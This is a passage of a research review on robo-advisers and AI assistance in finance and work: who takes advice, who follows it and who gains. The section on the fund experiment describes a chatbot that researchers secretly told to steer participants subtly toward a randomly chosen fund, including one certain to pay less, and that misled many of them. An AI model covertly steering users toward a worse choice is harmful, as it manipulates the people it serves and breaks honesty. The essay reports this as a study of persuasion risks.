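As at the German brokerage, people who sign up may already have decided to invest differently. The French studies deal with this by comparing subscribers with people who started to sign up but dropped out, since both groups were interested enough to start. This comparison can't remove the effect of whatever made some people finish signing up.

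In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) tried to solve the problem using telephone calls made by an Indian brokerage. The brokerage had a portfolio tool that recommended a mix of individual shares and let the investor make all the trades with one click. On some days it asked its human advisers to phone clients and promote the tool. In their 2018 working paper, the researchers compared clients who answered and used the tool during the call with clients whom the advisers phoned on the same day but failed to reach.

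Chance largely determines which clients answer the phone, but those who answer then choose whether to use the tool. Clients who answered and declined appear in neither group, so some self-selection remains. Comparing everyone who answered with everyone who didn't would be a cleaner test and would measure the effect of the offer.

In simple before-and-after comparisons, clients who held shares in only one or two companies roughly doubled that number, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned higher returns. Clients who already held shares in more than ten companies ended up with slightly fewer, paid more in trading fees and earned no more. In the telephone comparison, clients with few holdings still bought shares in more companies, but the estimated effect on volatility was indistinguishable from zero and did not vary clearly with how diversified clients had been. The claim that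 the tool made undiversified clients safer therefore depends on the before-and-after comparisons, which can't rule out that these clients were about to diversify anyway.

*Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024) studies what happened after the US robo-adviser Wealthfront unexpectedly cut its minimum investment from $5,000 to $500 in July 2015. It compares people with between $1,000 and $42,000 in savings and investments, many of whom the old minimum had shut out, with wealthier people, whom it had hardly affected. The less wealthy group's share of new customers was more than double its share of existing ones, a difference of 16 percentage points. Over half of the customers from this group who joined before the cut had started with exactly $5,000, which suggests that many would have preferred to invest less.

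Reher and Sokolinski valued the benefit using a model of saving over a lifetime instead of the returns customers happened to earn. They estimate that access was worth 0.8% of lifetime consumption to the new customers. The gain was 1.7% for those over 55 but only 0.6% for those under 35, because many younger people would eventually have saved enough to meet the old minimum. The gain would have been 70% smaller without the improvement in diversification, while differences in exposure to the stock market had almost no effect on it. A gain from spreading risk is easier to call a better outcome than one from holding more shares, though the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about returns and preferences.

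### Robots that advise and robots that manage the money

Wealthfront's and Vanguard's robo-advisers make the trades once a customer has signed up, so customers automatically follow the advice until they leave. The French robo-adviser and the Indian tool recommend changes, and the investor has to agree to each one.

Rossi and Utkus argue that automatic implementation is crucial for financial advice to work. They point to the German brokerage experiment, in which most customers who accepted advice then followed none of it. The French records suggest that automatic implementation may matter less when the advice is easy to follow. Bianchi and Brière calculated that subscribers would have earned an average of only 0.025 points more a year if the robot had rebalanced their portfolios without asking. However, investors were less likely to follow the robot when markets fell in late 2018 and early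 2020, so a longer slump might have increased the loss from leaving them in control.

The figure of 0.025 points also covers only people who had accepted the robot, so it excludes whatever the others lost by declining. Delegation doesn't prevent such losses, because people can decline a managed service too. At Vanguard, 61% of those who began to enrol did not sign up, compared with more than 90% in France. But Vanguard's customers were wealthier and spoke to a human adviser before deciding, so the difference may have little to do with delegation.

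Handing over the money sets both c and w to 1 in the formula for benefit. For the three invented users in the earlier example, with 90% of answers right, this would raise the confident novice's benefit from 34 to 170 and the deferential novice's from 76 to 80, while the expert's would stay at 8. Delegation helps most when people would otherwise ignore good advice, provided they are willing to delegate.

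It also stops the expert from rejecting wrong answers, which would raise the expert's break-even accuracy from 50% to 83%. None of these records identifies which recommendations were wrong, so they can't show how much being able to reject wrong advice is worth in practice, or whether vulnerable investors follow bad advice too readily.

### Do the neediest investors benefit least?

Among people who used a robo-adviser, the records mostly contradict the need claim. In France, the United States and India, those who started with the poorest portfolios tended to gain most, although regression to the mean and self-selection make the size of their advantage uncertain. In India, they were also more likely to act after using the tool. About 38% of clients who held shares in one or two companies increased the number of companies they held, compared with 22% of those who held more than ten. This comparison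 is only a rough measure of adherence, because the tool had less reason to tell well-diversified clients to add more.

The evidence on take-up is more mixed. Vanguard's customer records again contradict the claim about need. People were more likely to sign up if they had volatile portfolios, high fund fees, a lot of cash and few foreign assets. A one-standard-deviation increase in fund fees raised the chance of signing up by 3.5 percentage points, from a base of 21%, while a one-standard-deviation increase in wealth lowered it by 3.7 points.

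Customers who had paid higher fund fees, and so had more to gain, were also slightly less likely to quit. Those who had held more in shares, and so had less to gain, quit more often. But these tendencies are weak. Customers' characteristics, market conditions and contact with advisers together explain only 4% of the variation in who signed up, and most characteristics don't predict who left. Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive, not causal. Everyone in the data had shown some interest in advice, so the results don't cover people who never considered it.

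Vanguard attracted less wealthy customers more easily but kept a smaller share of them. After four years, 76% of those with under $500,000 remained, compared with almost 90% of those with more than $1 million. This may be because the smaller accounts came without a dedicated human adviser. Among customers with the same level of service, the wealthier ones were more likely to leave. That explanation would fit the savings bank experiment, in which a banker's name made people more willing to follow advice.

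In France, people's past investment performance made little difference to whether they subscribed, and those with small accounts were more likely to subscribe. The exception is India, where clients who used the tool had more money invested than those who didn't, logged in more often (658 times against 433 over the period) and chose better-performing shares. D'Acunto and colleagues describe these clients as more sophisticated, much as the German researchers described the customers who accepted their offer.

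Wealthfront's experience suggests that providers cause some of the low take-up by setting high minimum investments, since many less wealthy people joined as soon as they could afford the minimum. But lowering it to $500 brought in no more customers from the poorest fifth of Americans, who had less than $1,000 in savings and investments. For many of them, $500 would have been most of what they had. Advice on which debt to pay off first may help them more than a better portfolio.

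## Controlled experiments on debt, pensions and fund choice

Debt repayment is a good test of whether people follow correct advice, because the best answer doesn't depend on anyone's appetite for risk or guesses about the market. In summer 2020 the FCA ran an online experiment in which Chak, Croxson and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Household Debt Management with Robo-Advice*, set repayment problems for 3,423 UK adults. One problem gave participants £1,000 to divide among three debts:

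- £1,040.55 at 22.5% a year;
- £466.74 at 45.9%;
- £879.04 at 49.5%.

The cheapest plan pays off the 49.5% debt and puts the remaining £120.96 towards the 45.9% one, which leaves £28.81 of interest to pay next month. The worst plan puts everything into the largest debt, which has the lowest rate, and leaves £45.57 of interest. A good choice can therefore save at most £16.76. Someone who splits the money equally pays about £34.93 in interest and loses just over a third of that saving.

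Participants solved three problems alone, then three in which some could get help, then three more alone. In the first three, they missed an average of 21.9% of the possible saving. For the middle three, they were randomly assigned to a control group or to one of four groups that could ask a robo-adviser for the answer, either free or for a fee, and with or without an explanation. The robo-adviser filled in the cheapest plan for them. Participants knew this plan was the best one available, but they could change it before moving on.

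People asked for free advice in 75.3% of the problems. Those who received it lost 19.6 percentage points less than the control group, which almost eliminated the loss. The remaining loss came from the 5.7% who overrode the plan. Averaged over everyone offered free advice, including those who declined it, the loss was 14.6 points smaller than the control group's. Dividing 14.6 by the take-up rate of 0.753 gives 19.4, very close to the 19.6 from comparing users with the control group directly, so self-selection seems to have distorted that comparison very little.

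Few of the German brokerage's customers accepted free advice or followed it, but the debt experiment removed nearly every obstacle those customers had faced. Participants saw the advice during a task they had already agreed to do, they knew it was right, and following it took no more effort than leaving the screen as it was. The experiment's results are probably close to the best that correct advice can achieve.

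### Who wanted help with their debts

If the need claim is right, people who handle debt badly will want advice least. Before anyone received help, the least financially literate third of participants were clearly the worst at these problems. In the control group, the most literate third lost about 14 fewer points than the least literate third, after adjusting for age and education.

Yet the least literate participants were as likely as anyone to ask for free advice. When they had to pay for it, they were more likely to ask, with demand 9.7 points higher in the least literate third than in the most literate. They also gained the most from free advice. Part of this is automatic, because a perfect plan saves the most for people who would have made the biggest mistakes, but only if they follow it. Chak and colleagues write that less literate participants followed the plan in full more often,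 though their regression for the first assisted problem shows no clear relationship between literacy and overriding the plan. In either case, the need claim does not hold in this experiment.

The evidence better supports the claim about confidence, though again only when people had to pay. Demand for paid advice was 11.9 points lower in the most confident third than in the least confident third. For free advice the gap was 3.8 points, which could be due to chance. Confident people did no better without advice than others with similar literacy and numeracy, so they had no good reason to decline it. Of those who didn't use the tool, 54% wanted to make their own decisions and 21% thought they could do better than the tool, which was impossible.

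People may also overpay for advice. Each person who wanted paid advice named a maximum price, and a computer sold them the advice at a randomly drawn price if that price was below their maximum. This rule meant that nobody gained by understating what the advice was worth to them. The average maximum was 34.7% of the largest possible saving, although participants had been losing only about 22% on their own. The least literate participants offered the most, and the gap between their offers and other people's was larger than the gap in losses.

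A seller who charged as much as such customers would pay could leave them poorer even if the advice were flawless. But the offers may be inflated, because the screen showed how much the best possible plan saved compared with the worst, which few people would have chosen. Some participants may also have been paying to avoid effort, since 30% liked the tool because it spared them from thinking about the problem.

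### Advice and learning

People who are spared the thinking could also learn less. In the last three problems, which everyone solved alone, the control group lost 2.6 points less than in the first three. The groups offered advice improved less, by 1.0 point if the advice came without an explanation and by 2.1 if it came with one. The control group had practised on three more problems, and Chak and colleagues conclude that using robo-advice crowds out learning by doing.

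The evidence for this is weak. The gap between 2.6 and 1.0 is small and, judging by the published p-values, could be due to chance. The comparison also pools free and paid advice. Fewer than a quarter of people in the paid groups received any advice, so most of them had practised about as much as the control group, which would tend to hide an effect of using the tool. Participants also didn't find out whether their answers were right, which must have limited what they could learn from practice.

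The evidence is firmer that seeing correct answers taught people very little. Even the group that could read why the robo-adviser put the most expensive debt first later lost about 20% of the possible saving when deciding without the adviser. People also accepted free advice less often when it came with an explanation (69.9% of problems) than when it came without one (80.5%). A borrower who loses access to such a tool will probably make nearly the same mistakes as before, so a lender or charity that offers it for a few months can't count on lasting benefits.

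### How far people move towards a recommendation

Pension advice has no single correct answer, but an experiment can still measure its influence by varying the recommendation. Choi and colleagues did this with two portfolios from OpenAI models current in spring 2024. Given the same table of past returns and risks, GPT-4 Turbo put 60% of the money into high-risk products, while GPT-4o put in 20%.

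To calculate pass-through, the researchers drew a line from the conservative portfolio, at 0, to the aggressive one, at 1, and found the point on it nearest to each person's final choice. Employees who saw the aggressive portfolio ended up 0.37 higher on this scale than those who saw the conservative one, after adjusting for their starting positions. The share in high-risk products differed by 40 percentage points between the two recommendations and by about 14 between the two groups' final portfolios.

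Few people copied the advice or rejected it outright. After seeing the recommendation, 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards it. On average, they moved about halfway, and they often made other changes that the AI had not suggested. Pass-through was 41% with a short written rationale and 32% without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

The aggressive recommendation raised both expected return and volatility, and the two groups' Sharpe ratios, which measure excess return per unit of risk, did not differ detectably. Every participant received one of the two recommendations, so it is unknown whether either was better than no advice. Average Sharpe ratios rose slightly after the advice, but that gain disappears if the products' returns are even modestly correlated.

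The advice changed people's portfolios without making them more efficient, which matters because the recommendation a person receives depends partly on chance. Choi and colleagues asked each model the same question 100 times and used its most common answer, which GPT-4 Turbo gave 32 times and GPT-4o gave 16 times. An employee who consulted either model privately might have seen a different portfolio from a colleague who typed the same words. If pass-through were similar outside the experiment, over a third of that random difference would carry over into their pension portfolios.

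These results give little support to the claim about need. The 59% of employees whose original portfolios had a lower Sharpe ratio than the recommendation changed their portfolios more than the others did. They ended up no closer to the recommendation than the others, though they also didn't follow it any less.

### Talking people into the worse fund

The robo-adviser in the debt experiment was always right, so the experiment could measure under-reliance but not over-reliance. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested both with a choice between two funds, one of which was certain to pay less.

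Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. The first fund took 2 units from each contribution and 9% of the final value, and the second took 6 units and 3%. After fees and before any growth, a contribution of 45 units is worth 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 units in the first fund and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 in the second. The index multiplies both figures equally, so someone who invests 45 units a period ends up with more in the first fund whatever the market does. For someone who invests all 100 units, the figures are 89.2 and 91.2, so the second fund is better. The two funds give the same result when each contribution is just below 67 units.

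Of the 300 people who chose without advice, 63.7% picked the better fund. Another 600 discussed the choice with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. In a separate check, the model identified the better fund 99% of the time when asked neutrally. But with participants, the researchers told it to steer each person subtly towards one fund, chosen at random, and let it choose its own arguments. Participants did not know about this instruction.

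The better fund was chosen by 87.2% of people when the chatbot promoted it, but by only 34.4% when the chatbot promoted the worse one. If the chatbot never drove anyone away from the fund it promoted, then promoting the better fund corrected the choice of about 65% of the people who would have chosen wrongly, and promoting the worse one misled about 46% of those who would have chosen correctly. By the same narrow measure of over-reliance, wrong advice misled only 1.7% in the quiz study of teams. The two tasks differ in many ways, including that only the fund chatbot was meant to persuade.

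Participants barely noticed the difference in quality, rating their satisfaction with the advice 4.08 out of 5 when the chatbot promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Most conversations were very short, and investors most often sent only one message.

Paid human advisers were less persuasive than the chatbot in both directions. When members of the public earned a commission for selling a particular fund, 80.1% of investors chose the better fund if the adviser promoted it and 48.8% if the adviser promoted the other. People who said they worked as financial advisers were almost as good as the chatbot at selling the worse fund, with 38.4% of investors choosing the better one, though that comparison included only 200 investors. Customers at the savings bank had followed advice more when it carried a banker's name, but the recommendations compared there were identical,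 whereas here each adviser made their own case.

### Does financial knowledge protect people?

Results for people who invested different amounts show how much a chatbot's value depends on what its users would do without it. The last column below shows how often the chatbot would have to promote the better fund for its users to choose correctly as often as they would unaided. It follows from the other three columns, which Greubel and colleagues report for the neutrally presented chatbot.

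| Investors | Correct without advice | Correct when it promotes the better fund | Correct when it promotes the worse fund | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.7% | 87.2% | 34.4% | 55% |
| Invested 67 units or more | 87.7% | 95.0% | 48.4% | 84% |
| Invested 66 units or fewer | 28.1% | 74.4% | 15.8% | 21% |

People who invested less chose badly on their own, so even a chatbot that was usually wrong could have helped them. People who invested more could gain little from the chatbot's advice and could lose a lot by following it when it was wrong. More than half of them chose the worse fund when the chatbot promoted it, which might suggest that skill offers little protection against bad advice.

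But their unaided success was partly luck. Most people without advice chose the fund with the lower percentage charge however much they had invested, perhaps because they knew that low annual charges are usually a good sign. This choice was right only for people with large investments. Many of the people the chatbot misled were therefore abandoning a rule of thumb rather than a correct calculation.

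Financial literacy, tested directly with four questions, appeared to give participants modest protection against bad advice. For each extra question they answered correctly, participants were about five percentage points more likely to resist the chatbot when it promoted the worse fund. Literacy made no clear difference when the chatbot promoted the better fund. The average score was about 3.5, so the experiment included few people with very poor financial knowledge.

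Schoar and Sun (2025), in *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs*, found a much larger difference, using human actors instead of AI. In 2012 they invited 521 people to laboratories at MIT and Harvard and showed each a randomly chosen video of four to six minutes. The adviser in the video recommended either cheap index funds (passive investing) or paying fund managers to pick shares and time the market (active investing). Most academic research favours passive investing for ordinary savers, mainly because active funds charge more.

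The researchers measured beliefs before and after the video on a scale from −4 (strongly active) to +4 (strongly passive). They counted people as highly literate if they answered at least six of eight financial questions correctly. The table shows the average change in belief among people whose video contradicted their initial belief.

| Financial literacy | Movement towards passive investing after the passive video | Movement towards active investing after the active video |
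|---|---|---|
| High | 2.8 points | 0.85 points |
| Low | 3.3 points | 2.3 points |

Both groups accepted the better advice, but only the literate group largely resisted the worse advice. Less literate participants also gave similar ratings to all the advice, regardless of which video they saw or what they had believed before. In the benefit formula, literacy hardly changed c, the rate of following right advice, but greatly reduced w, the rate of following wrong advice.

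This again contradicts the need claim. It is also the best evidence so far for part of the vulnerability claim, if people who know little about finance also tend to be the ones a mistake would hurt most. Schoar and Sun suggest that less literate people may seldom seek advice because they don't know about it, not because they resist it. Their review of earlier research describes the same pattern as the German evidence, with financially literate people more likely to seek advice but less likely to follow it.

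Knowledge probably protected people better in Boston than in the fund experiment because a well-informed American investor in 2012 had very likely heard the case for index funds. Participants in the fund experiment could not have known the two funds, which were invented, and to check the chatbot's claims they had to work out how two fees interacted. General financial literacy may offer little protection against a persuasive answer to an unfamiliar question.

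### Telling people about a conflict of interest

If people can't judge advice, they might at least judge the adviser's motives. The two experiments disagree on whether they do.

Greubel and colleagues told a further group of investors that the chatbot belonged to their bank and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund the investor chose. This warning had no detectable effect. The better fund's share was 90.0% when the chatbot promoted it and 35.2% when it promoted the other fund, almost the same as without the warning.

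In the video experiment, viewers' beliefs moved 1.7 points towards the advice when the adviser said they earned a flat fee, and 0.94 points when the adviser said they earned commission. The difference was larger among less literate viewers, who seem to have relied on the adviser's pay instead of judging the argument.

One explanation is that a commission is a familiar reason for suspicion, whereas investors knew that the bank's bonus existed but not how large it was or which fund would trigger it. People may also expect a chatbot to be impartial whoever owns it. Neither experiment tests these explanations.

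Even where disclosure worked, it led viewers to discount good advice from commissioned advisers along with bad, because the actors gave the same advice whatever they said about their pay. Greubel and colleagues propose that firms instead block any recommendation of a product that is certain to pay less than an equivalent one, unless they can document why it suits that client. This rule would have blocked every bad recommendation in their experiment, though it would not have blocked the active-investing video, because active funds sometimes earn more than passive ones.

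### Confident people who dismiss good advice

In three of the experiments, confident people used advice less. They included the borrowers who wouldn't pay for it and the Korean employees who wrongly believed that their own portfolio beat the recommendation on both return and risk. These employees moved their portfolios about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They changed their portfolios just as much as others did, but more of the change went in directions the AI had not suggested. Choi and colleagues asked about these beliefs after people had made their final choices, so some may have ignored the advice first and overstated how good their own portfolio was afterwards.

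Schoar and Sun avoided that problem by asking people to rate their own financial knowledge before the video. They then removed the part of each rating that test scores could explain. People one standard deviation more confident than average moved about 15% less towards the advice they heard.

In the 2025 paper, the clearest resistance to the passive video came from confident people who scored well on the test and already favoured active investing. Among less literate participants, confidence had little effect on how they rated advice that contradicted their views, and the overconfident were not especially resistant to it. These findings do not support what Schoar says in an MIT Sloan article about the experiment, Vereckey's *Want to invest wisely?*. She describes people who overestimate their knowledge, like the confident novice in the earlier example, as "maybe most at risk", because they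 turn down good advice and look for advisers who recommend active investing.

The confidence claim holds as a tendency, but these results don't show that unjustified confidence is its main cause. Someone who scores seven out of eight and still thinks they can beat the market may be harder to help than someone who knows little but claims to know a lot. The finding about overconfident novices is also less certain because extreme overconfidence was fairly uncommon in the Boston sample.

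### What was at stake

Mistakes in these experiments cost participants very little. Participants in the debt experiment earned 10p for every £8 they saved, up to £2, so the person who split £1,000 equally among the three debts would have lost less than 8p. In the fund experiment, choosing the worse fund cost no more than about 9p if the index grew at its average rate. The Korean employees could win up to 30,000 won (a little over $20), but the pension was hypothetical. The Boston participants had a chance of winning $3,000 in the fund they picked, but the researchers had matched each active fund with an index fund of similar risk and return after fees. Watching the passive video made people who had favoured active investing 58 percentage points more likely to pick an index fund, but picking one here didn't make them better off.

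People with only pennies to lose may follow whatever advice is on the screen, which would exaggerate both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. With a real pension, they might ask a relative or wait a week. But the difference in fees between two real funds can look just as trivial, at a fraction of a percent a year, even though the loss builds up over decades. Real savers may therefore be no more inclined to check the advice than the people who stood to lose 9p.

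Following advice is also harder outside an experiment. The debt experiment gave participants £1,000 and moved it wherever they chose, while a real borrower has to find spare money, deal with several lenders and do it again the next month. An override rate of 5.7% is therefore weak evidence of how many borrowers would manage to follow the advice in practice.

The samples also limit how widely the results apply. The FCA's recruiter used quotas to match the UK adult population, but people who take online surveys may trust software more than most people do. The fund experiment's investors had an average age of 32, about two-thirds had a degree, and roughly half of those given the chatbot already used generative AI daily or almost daily. The pension experiment covered employees aged 35 to 55 using desktop or laptop computers. People who are old, ill or uneasy with technology could respond quite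 differently.

Most importantly, nobody in these experiments could be badly hurt, so they provide much more evidence about need and confidence than about vulnerability. The closest measure of vulnerability is a question in the debt experiment about borrowing in the previous year. People who had borrowed were about five percentage points more likely to ask for free advice, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and no more or less likely to override it. But that group includes anyone with a car loan, and the advice they received was never wrong.

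## Ability, confidence and gains from AI help at work

Confident borrowers in the UK debt experiment were less willing to pay for good advice, but discounting advice is a habit that most people share. Psychologists measure it with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone guesses they will need £20,000 a year in retirement, hears an adviser say £30,000, and settles on £23,000. They have moved £3,000 out of a possible £10,000, so the weight of advice is 0.3. Someone who ignores the adviser scores 0, and someone who copies the adviser scores 1.

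In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), the psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found that people gave their own estimates more weight than an adviser's. They suggested that this happens because people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for the adviser's. If so, someone who can think of many reasons for an answer will feel surer of it and change it less in response to advice, whether or not the reasons are good.

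This habit does little harm when the adviser is no better than the person advised, but more when the adviser is much better. If the two make unrelated errors of the same typical size, the best weight is 0.5, which cuts the person's typical error by 29%, while a weight of 0.3 still cuts it by 24%. If the adviser's typical error is half the person's, the best weight is 0.8, which cuts the person's typical error by 55%, while a weight of 0.3 cuts it by only 28%.

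Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

### Weak performers who know they are weak

*The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* measures ability and confidence separately, which is necessary to test whether self-knowledge helps people use advice. Caplin, Deming and colleagues showed 160 photographs of faces to 732 Americans recruited online and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. Half the people in the photographs were aged 16 to 19 and the rest 23 to 26. Participants could win a $5 bonus, and honest answers gave them the best chance of winning it.

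The researchers randomly chose 493 participants to see an AI's estimate beside half of the photographs. The AI was an image-recognition model from 2018, and participants knew that it was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. It was more accurate than about 94% of the people who worked alone. Nobody learned during the task whether their answers were right.

Ability was the share of photographs a person classified correctly without help. Confidence was the probability they gave to their own answer, so someone who saw a 30% chance that a person was over 21 was 70% confident that the person was younger. Calibration was the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and a smaller gap meant better calibration. Four in five participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. The researchers measured these traits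 on one set of photographs and the benefit of AI on another, so that bad luck on one set could not make someone appear both less able and more helped by AI.

The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. The table shows the gains that the published regression implies for people one standard deviation above or below average on each trait.

| | Good calibration | Poor calibration |
|---|---|---|
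| Low ability | 9.7 points | 7.0 points |
| High ability | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |

People of low ability had the most to gain from the AI's help, and those who knew their ability was low missed less of that gain. Overconfident participants did relatively badly on photographs where the AI was right, which suggests they relied on it too little. Underconfident participants did relatively badly on photographs where it was wrong, which suggests they relied on it too much.

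Most participants were overconfident, and for them, better calibration at a given level of ability means less confidence. The result therefore supports the confidence claim, but it comes from a setting where nearly everyone should have deferred to the AI more. Even when they could see the AI's estimates, 68% of participants did worse than they would have done by copying them every time. If the AI had been less accurate, the people who doubted themselves might have gained least.

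Caplin and colleagues also estimated how calibration affects inequality. Without AI, the gap in predicted accuracy between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 5.84 points. AI help cut it to 3.86, a fall of 34%. In a simulation where everyone was perfectly calibrated, AI cut it to 2.30, a fall of 61%, because the weakest participants also tended to be the worst calibrated. That link is partly due to how calibration is measured. If two overconfident people are equally confident, the one who gets fewer answers right has a larger gap between confidence and accuracy.

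The simulation also assumes that correcting people's confidence would change how they use AI as much as natural differences in calibration do. The experiment did not correct anyone's confidence, but *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) describes one that tried to. Participants who had help calibrating their confidence ended up more accurate than both their own first answers and the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time. Participants without this help did not beat the AI. However, the calibration exercise seems to have improved people's first answers as well, so better use of the AI may explain only part of the gain.

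Using AI may make people worse at judging their own performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI help raised people's scores by about three points but left them overestimating their performance by about four. If that is typical, weak performers who start out with a suitably modest view of their ability may become overconfident when they use AI.

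The pattern is much weaker among professionals. In the November 2026 version of Martin's study, which covers all 227 radiologists in the data, AI raised average accuracy by half a percentage point, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Radiologists one standard deviation less accurate than average gained about 0.7 points more, and those one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 0.5 points more. Accuracy alone predicted the gain less well, as would be expected if poor calibration kept some of the less accurate radiologists from gaining more. But the link between calibration and gains is not statistically clear when Martin uses a finer measure that compares confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence. Most of the radiologists also judged different X-rays with and without AI, which makes their individual gains harder to measure.

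### Support agents who received suggested replies

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents who answered technical questions from small businesses for a large software company. About a third of them eventually received an AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, which followed each customer chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. The developers had trained the assistant on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

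Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more. The most skilled fifth worked at about the same rate, but the share of problems they resolved and their customers' satisfaction both fell slightly.

Managers decided when each agent would get access, so this was not a randomised experiment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each agent's performance before and after access with that of agents who did not yet have it. Their plots of productivity over time show that agents of every skill level improved after the assistant arrived, which regression to the mean alone would not produce. It could still explain some of the weak performers' gains, as with the French savers.

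On average, agents followed 38% of the suggestions they received. Those who followed the fewest in their first month became about 10% more productive, while those who followed the most improved by nearly 25%. Self-selection may explain part of that difference.

High-skill and low-skill agents followed suggestions at similar rates, which matters more for the need claim. In the formula for benefit, c hardly varied with G. The least skilled agents gained most because each useful suggestion was worth more to them, and nothing suggests that they were more obedient or that they resisted help.

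Agents with more than a year in the job initially followed 30% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 37% for those with less than three months. Within five months the two rates had converged. Agents who initially followed less than a fifth of suggestions also increased the share they followed by more than half. Reluctance to take algorithmic advice seems to fade when people use it daily and can see how customers respond.

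Following AI suggestions more often does not always improve the work. The best customer-support agents increased their adherence as quickly as the others, even though the quality of their work slipped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these agents may have accepted adequate AI replies when they could have written better ones.

The agents also seem to have learned from the assistant, whereas participants in the debt experiment had learned little from seeing correct answers. During software outages, agents who had been using the assistant for several months still finished chats faster than before they received it. The gain appeared among agents who had followed many suggestions from the start, but not among those who had usually ignored them. These estimates are imprecise because outages were rare. Still, an agent who tries a suggested question and sees it solve the problem gets more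 instruction than a borrower who accepts a repayment plan and moves to the next screen.

*Generative AI in Action* reports a similar pattern in a randomised experiment at Alibaba among agents handling refunds and deliveries. With the assistant, the weakest agents received better customer ratings, while the strongest received worse ones and had more customers come back with the same problem. Over-reliance is an unlikely cause, because the strongest agents used the assistant less than others did and followed it less when they used it. They took longer to reply in the later stages of a chat and spent more time away from the chat, perhaps because the tool disrupted how they handled several customers at once. The formula leaves out this kind of harm because it treats an ignored suggestion as harmless.

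Caplin and colleagues cite a result from finance that also fits. When health-insurance brokers received AI support, the plans their retired clients chose improved by an average of $278, and the brokers' performance varied less.

### Kenyan business owners who chose from a list

The weakest users did worst when the AI gave business advice. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, including food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. In 2023 they gave a randomly chosen half of the owners a WhatsApp assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The other half received links to business training guides, which almost nobody mentioned using. The median owner was 26, had a degree and had been in business for a year.

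The researchers instructed the assistant to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions, and owners could type a number to learn more about one of them. The researchers also warned owners that some advice might be wrong and that they should think carefully about which suggestions to use.

Owners reported their revenue and profit in four surveys over the following two months. On average, access to the assistant had no detectable effect. But businesses that had been below the median beforehand performed nearly 10% worse than their counterparts in the control group (about 8% worse in a 2024 draft), while those above the median performed over 15% better. The loss is unlikely to be due to chance, even after a correction for the number of effects tested. The gain is less certain, with a corrected p-value of 0.09. The researchers had planned in advance to compare stronger and weaker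 businesses, rather than searching the results for a group that lost.

These are the effects of being offered the assistant, whether or not owners used it. Take-up does not explain the difference between the groups, since 90% of the weaker owners and 86% of the stronger ones asked the assistant at least one question. The median user in each group sent about nine messages. In the 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues report that a statistical model could not distinguish weak owners from strong ones using either the questions or the answers. Both groups were also more likely to describe changes to their business in words the assistant had used.

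Otis and colleagues conclude that weaker owners chose generic suggestions, such as advertising and cutting prices, while stronger owners chose ones that suited their business. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), the researchers give the examples of an internet café that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

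Two conversations that Otis and colleagues publish in full illustrate the difference. A milk seller with a below-median business asked what else to sell, chose other dairy products from the assistant's list, and later reported that customers disliked them and that a reliable supplier was hard to find. The owner of an above-median fast-food stall objected to the assistant's suggestions because distinctive dishes would cost more than low-income customers could pay and community events needed money. The assistant then offered cheaper versions, such as dishes made with affordable local ingredients and a loyalty scheme using paper cards. These two conversations were selected, so they can't show how common either approach was.

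### How strong is the evidence about price cuts?

For the statistical evidence, the researchers searched owners' short descriptions of recent changes to their businesses for words about discounts or advertising. The table combines the control group's figures with the estimated effects of the assistant.

| Owners | Mentioned discounts or advertising without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
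| Weaker businesses | 41% | 53% |
| Stronger businesses | 55% | 50% |

The rise among weaker owners is statistically significant, and so is the difference between the two groups' responses. But without the assistant, stronger owners mentioned these tactics more often than weaker ones did, and the assistant brought the weaker owners up to roughly the rate normal among successful businesses. So discounts and advertising can't be bad ideas in general. They may have been bad for these businesses, for instance because their profit margins were already thin, but the word search can't test that.

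Discounts and advertising also can't easily explain the whole loss of nearly 10%. Only about 12 more owners in every hundred mentioned them, so each of those 12 would have had to lose roughly 80% of their revenue and profit. Some owners who would have offered discounts anyway may have offered bigger ones, and some may not have mentioned theirs. Even so, other changes probably caused much of the loss. It is also unclear whether discounts reduced sales, because owners may cut prices when sales are already falling.

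Stronger owners were about 10 percentage points more likely to mention the assistant when describing their changes, while the 2-point rise among weaker owners could be due to chance. Stronger owners with the assistant also used uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", about a fifth more than those without it, which suggests their changes were more specific. Both findings fit the researchers' account, but owners whose changes had worked may also have been more eager to describe them and to credit the assistant.

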